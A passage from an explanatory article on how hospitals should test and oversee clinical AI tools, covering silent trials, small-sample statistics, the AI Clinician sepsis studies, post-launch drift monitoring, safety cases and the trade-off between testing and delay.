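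Another solution is to review only old, pseudonymised cases, in which researchers have replaced patients' names with codes. This spares reviewers the dilemma, but the patients can't benefit from the review. Hiding the model's output is easy to defend while the model is unproven, but becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that it finds patients whom doctors miss. A silent trial should therefore have a planned end and a date for an interim check.

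Patients don't have to consent to the AI Clinician's silent trial, according to its registry entry as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, although the study excludes anyone who has opted out of research use of their data. Not requiring consent seems reasonable for a trial that can't change treatment, but it gives the hospital more responsibility for what happens when a reviewer spots an emergency.

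### Why 300 clean cases are not enough

Suppose reviewers examine 300 recommendations in a silent trial and find none of them unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe recommendations is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians set the expression equal to 5% and solve for p. For large n, the answer is close to

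p = 3/n

If reviewers find no unsafe recommendations in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 in every 10,000, according to the rule of three. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases with no unsafe recommendations. A single unsafe recommendation among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in which the system will be used. Three hundred recommendations for the same 20 patients provide much less evidence than 300 for different patients. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe recommendation. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%.

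The Toronto results show how easily small samples can look reassuring. In the second silent trial, the model caught all the obstructed kidneys in girls, and the study gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but there were only six such observations. The usual approximation is too rough for so few cases, and the exact formula gives a possible miss rate of up to 39%. The researchers took the high catch rates in every subgroup as support for the model's overall safety, but six observations are too few to support that conclusion.

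### From simulation to a randomized trial

Silent trials measure the software's output, but advice can change a physician's decision in ways that the quality of the output doesn't predict. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations should also measure these indirect effects. Researchers can first measure them in simulation, where they can also deliberately show physicians dangerous advice, as the London team did.

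A computer can also simulate the hospital around the physician. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes programs that represent patients' arrivals, staff numbers, delays and how often clinicians follow the AI's advice. Such a model can show before launch that an alert would send more patients to intensive care than there are beds. The review found at least 886 studies of decision support over three decades, fewer than 3% of which had used this method. A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, however, and the share of physicians who will follow the advice is usually a guess until someone has tried the tool.

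In a small supervised live study, treating physicians see the advice for real patients while researchers watch closely. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting such studies that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe, among other things, how users interacted with the system, how often they departed from its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. They can then see, for example, whether physicians misread a dose per hour as a dose per kilogram.

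DECIDE-AI covers what to report but sets no pass mark. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* notes that guidelines such as DECIDE-AI, and CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, don't by themselves establish that a study was sound or that a tool works. A hospital still has to decide beforehand which results would stop it from going further.

A supervised study of perhaps 50 patients is also far too small to show whether the system reduces deaths, so the next stage is a randomized trial. Few products reach that stage. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials and found that three had been evaluated for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or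 readmission. Many of the devices analyse images and may not need a mortality trial, but a system that recommends vasopressor doses surely needs one.

### The AI Clinician's two hospital studies

The AI Clinician's developers planned most of these stages, and their progress shows how long the process can take. In October 2018, Digital Health's *Imperial College scientists create AI system to help treat sepsis* (2018) reported that the team hoped to trial the system in UK intensive care units. The silent trial, called XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion more than three years later, on 25 January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*.

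Syfrah (2022), which reproduces the registry record, gives a start date of 24 March 2022, a planned end in August 2024 and a target of 15 participants. The main measures included the share of data fields available around the clock, delays and crashes, and doctors' ratings of the recommended doses. These were sensible choices for a first connection to live records, but the study was too small to establish safety. Even if all 15 participants were patients and none received an unsafe recommendation, up to 18% of similar patients might still receive one.

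MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next study, XP2, which would run the system in real time in four intensive care units across two London hospital trusts to prepare for a large randomized trial. Doctors would record whether each recommended dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their own prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. According to Syfrah (2023), the study was planned for February to June 2023 with 64 participants, and researchers would follow patients' organ function for up to 48 hours after each decision.

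The registry lists XP2 as an observational study, but a doctor who changes a prescription after seeing the AI's advice changes the patient's treatment. A hospital running such a study should watch for harm as closely as it would in a treatment trial.

Neither study appears to have published results as of December 2026. The registry lists the status of both as unknown, which means that a study has passed its planned end date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. It doesn't mean that the study failed. XP1's record was last updated in October 2023, when one trust was recruiting and the other had not started. XP2's was last updated in February 2023, before the study was due to begin.

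The records also conflict on whether XP1 had finished. XP2's entry, submitted in January 2023, refers to XP1 in the past tense, but XP1 was still listed as recruiting nine months later. The entry also describes XP1 as showing batches of pseudonymised data to off-duty doctors. If the doctors saw only batches, their reviews provide little evidence about whether the system could deliver advice in time for a treatment decision.

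HDR UK lists the team's project to test the AI Clinician on past records from Imperial's own hospitals and retrain it on UK data. Imperial College London's *AI partnership with California children’s hospital set to transform patient care* describes a children's version that draws on 36,000 American and 20,000 NHS records. But eight years after the original paper, there is no published evidence of what happens to patients when their doctors see the AI Clinician's advice.

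### Who watches the system after launch?

A randomized trial tests one version of the software in particular hospitals at a particular time. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or with one generation of equipment.

To detect harm from bad advice, a hospital has to record the physician's initial decision, the software's advice and version, the final order, and the patient's outcome. Suppose a physician intends to give 500 ml of fluid, the software recommends 1,000 ml, the physician orders 1,000 ml, and the patient needs a ventilator the next day. A log of only the advice and the order would show that the physician agreed with the software, but not that the advice led the physician to double the dose. The hospital needs the version because an update can introduce a fault, and the resulting harm could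 otherwise be mistaken for chance.

Some physicians do not have time to write down a decision for every patient before seeing the AI's advice. A hospital could ask for this only in a random sample of non-urgent cases and still learn how often the advice changes treatment.

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct and indirect ways for hospitals to check for drift, a gradual or sudden change in a model's performance. Direct checks compare the model's outputs with what happened to patients. They can be slow, and they can mislead when staff prevent an event because the model predicted it. Indirect checks look for changes in the model's inputs or outputs. A computer can run them daily without waiting for outcomes.

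The Toronto case shows that indirect checks are useful but limited. A simple check of file types would have revealed the change from JPEG to PNG at once. A check of patients' ages would also have raised an alarm, but the difference in age explained almost none of the failure, so somebody still has to investigate whether a change matters. Of the 39 sources that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, only nine reported testing or use of the monitoring method in a clinic.

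Direct checks also need many cases. Suppose 1% of a system's recommendations are unsafe and an update raises this to 2%. If experts review 200 random recommendations a month, they should find about two unsafe ones before the update and four after. An alarm set at six or more would go off falsely about once in five years, but would take almost five months on average to detect the doubling. Adding up the excess from month to month usually detects a small, lasting rise sooner.

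The hospital should set its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. One confirmed recommendation that could have killed a patient might be enough to suspend a dosing system until someone finds the cause, while a rise in false alarms might require only a new threshold. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each system have a named clinical owner, supported by a committee, and that the hospital keep an independent record of which version is running. The owner also needs the authority to switch the tool off at night without waiting for the committee or the vendor.

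Switching the AI off is safe only if staff can work without it. The hospital should keep the old procedure ready, have staff practise it, and be able to return to the previous version of the software.

It is unclear how many hospitals have formal arrangements for clinicians to keep overseeing AI after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continued oversight. Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. The finding doesn't establish this, because 12 studies are few and a hospital may have a working system that its researchers didn't report.

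*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that the literature incompletely describes how AI is governed after launch and contains little mature evidence from systems in routine use. The review doesn't conclude that such governance is absent, but a hospital looking for a proven method to copy will have difficulty finding one.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

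The stages produce a lot of separate evidence, and a safety case brings it together in a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Each claim in the argument needs evidence to support it. For a sepsis dosing system, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software rarely recommends a dangerous dose | Hazard analysis and silent trial | New hazards, or different patients |
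| It receives correct and timely data | Silent trial and daily input checks | A new monitor or record system |
| Physicians stop most dangerous doses | Simulation and supervised live study | Heavier workload, or growing trust in the software |
| Patients are not worse off overall | Randomized trial and outcome monitoring | An update, or a change in usual care |

The last column shows why the hospital has to keep updating the case. If it replaces its bedside monitors, the claim about correct data is unsupported until someone repeats the test, even though the model hasn't changed. Festor and colleagues used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which links each hazard in the clinic to a requirement for the model and then to evidence that the model meets it. Their study didn't cover deployment, and they describe the work as necessary but not sufficient.

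In England, two national standards already require safety cases for health software, whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that puts the software into use. Each organization must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. It must also reassess the risks when the software or its use changes. Two cases are useful because the manufacturer knows how the model works and the hospital knows how many patients each doctor has to look after.

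A safety case can also be completed without identifying serious dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A hospital's safety case could miss dangers in a similar way if the people preparing it assume that the AI is safe because physicians make the final decision. One protection is to have someone outside the project look for evidence against each claim.

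### Does this path delay tools that could save lives?

Delaying the use of clinical AI can lead to avoidable deaths. The AI Clinician's team estimated that the system could reduce mortality by 10% in relative terms, saving more than 1,000 lives a year in the UK, according to the silent trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Scientific American reports that another tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, ran at five Johns Hopkins sites over two years, and that the results suggested earlier diagnosis of sepsis and fewer deaths.

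But the estimate for the AI Clinician rests on past records, and the system might also do harm. Suppose it would either save or cost 1,000 lives a year, and that q is the probability that it saves them. Suppose also that a hospital system which launches it untested would use it for 10 years without discovering which is true. The expected number of lives saved by launching at once is

10,000q − 10,000(1 − q)

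If the hospitals instead test it for two years and then use it only if it works, they can expect to save 8,000q lives. Launching at once is better only if q is above 83%. That much confidence would be hard to justify for a system with no evidence beyond past records, given how often such results have failed to hold up.

If testing takes eight years, however, the threshold falls to 56%. The objection is therefore a good argument against slow testing but a weaker one against testing itself. The example understates the value of testing by assuming that nobody benefits from the tool during the trial. It also overstates that value by assuming that the trial always gives the right answer and that an ineffective tool would do as much harm as a good one would do good.

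Some stages needn't take long. Toronto's first silent trial lasted about five months and revealed a fault that would have made the model useless. Brooks, writing for Relias Media, describes a sepsis alert that ran silently for nine months while its developers examined its errors and adjusted it before launch. Hospitals can prepare the simulation and the live study during the same months. They can also match the testing to the risk. A tool that drafts a discharge letter for a doctor to edit doesn't need the same trial as one that recommends vasopressors.

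Large hospital groups usually can't launch a system everywhere at once, so they can run the rollout as a randomized trial by choosing at random which wards get it first. Patients on the remaining wards then form a fair comparison group.
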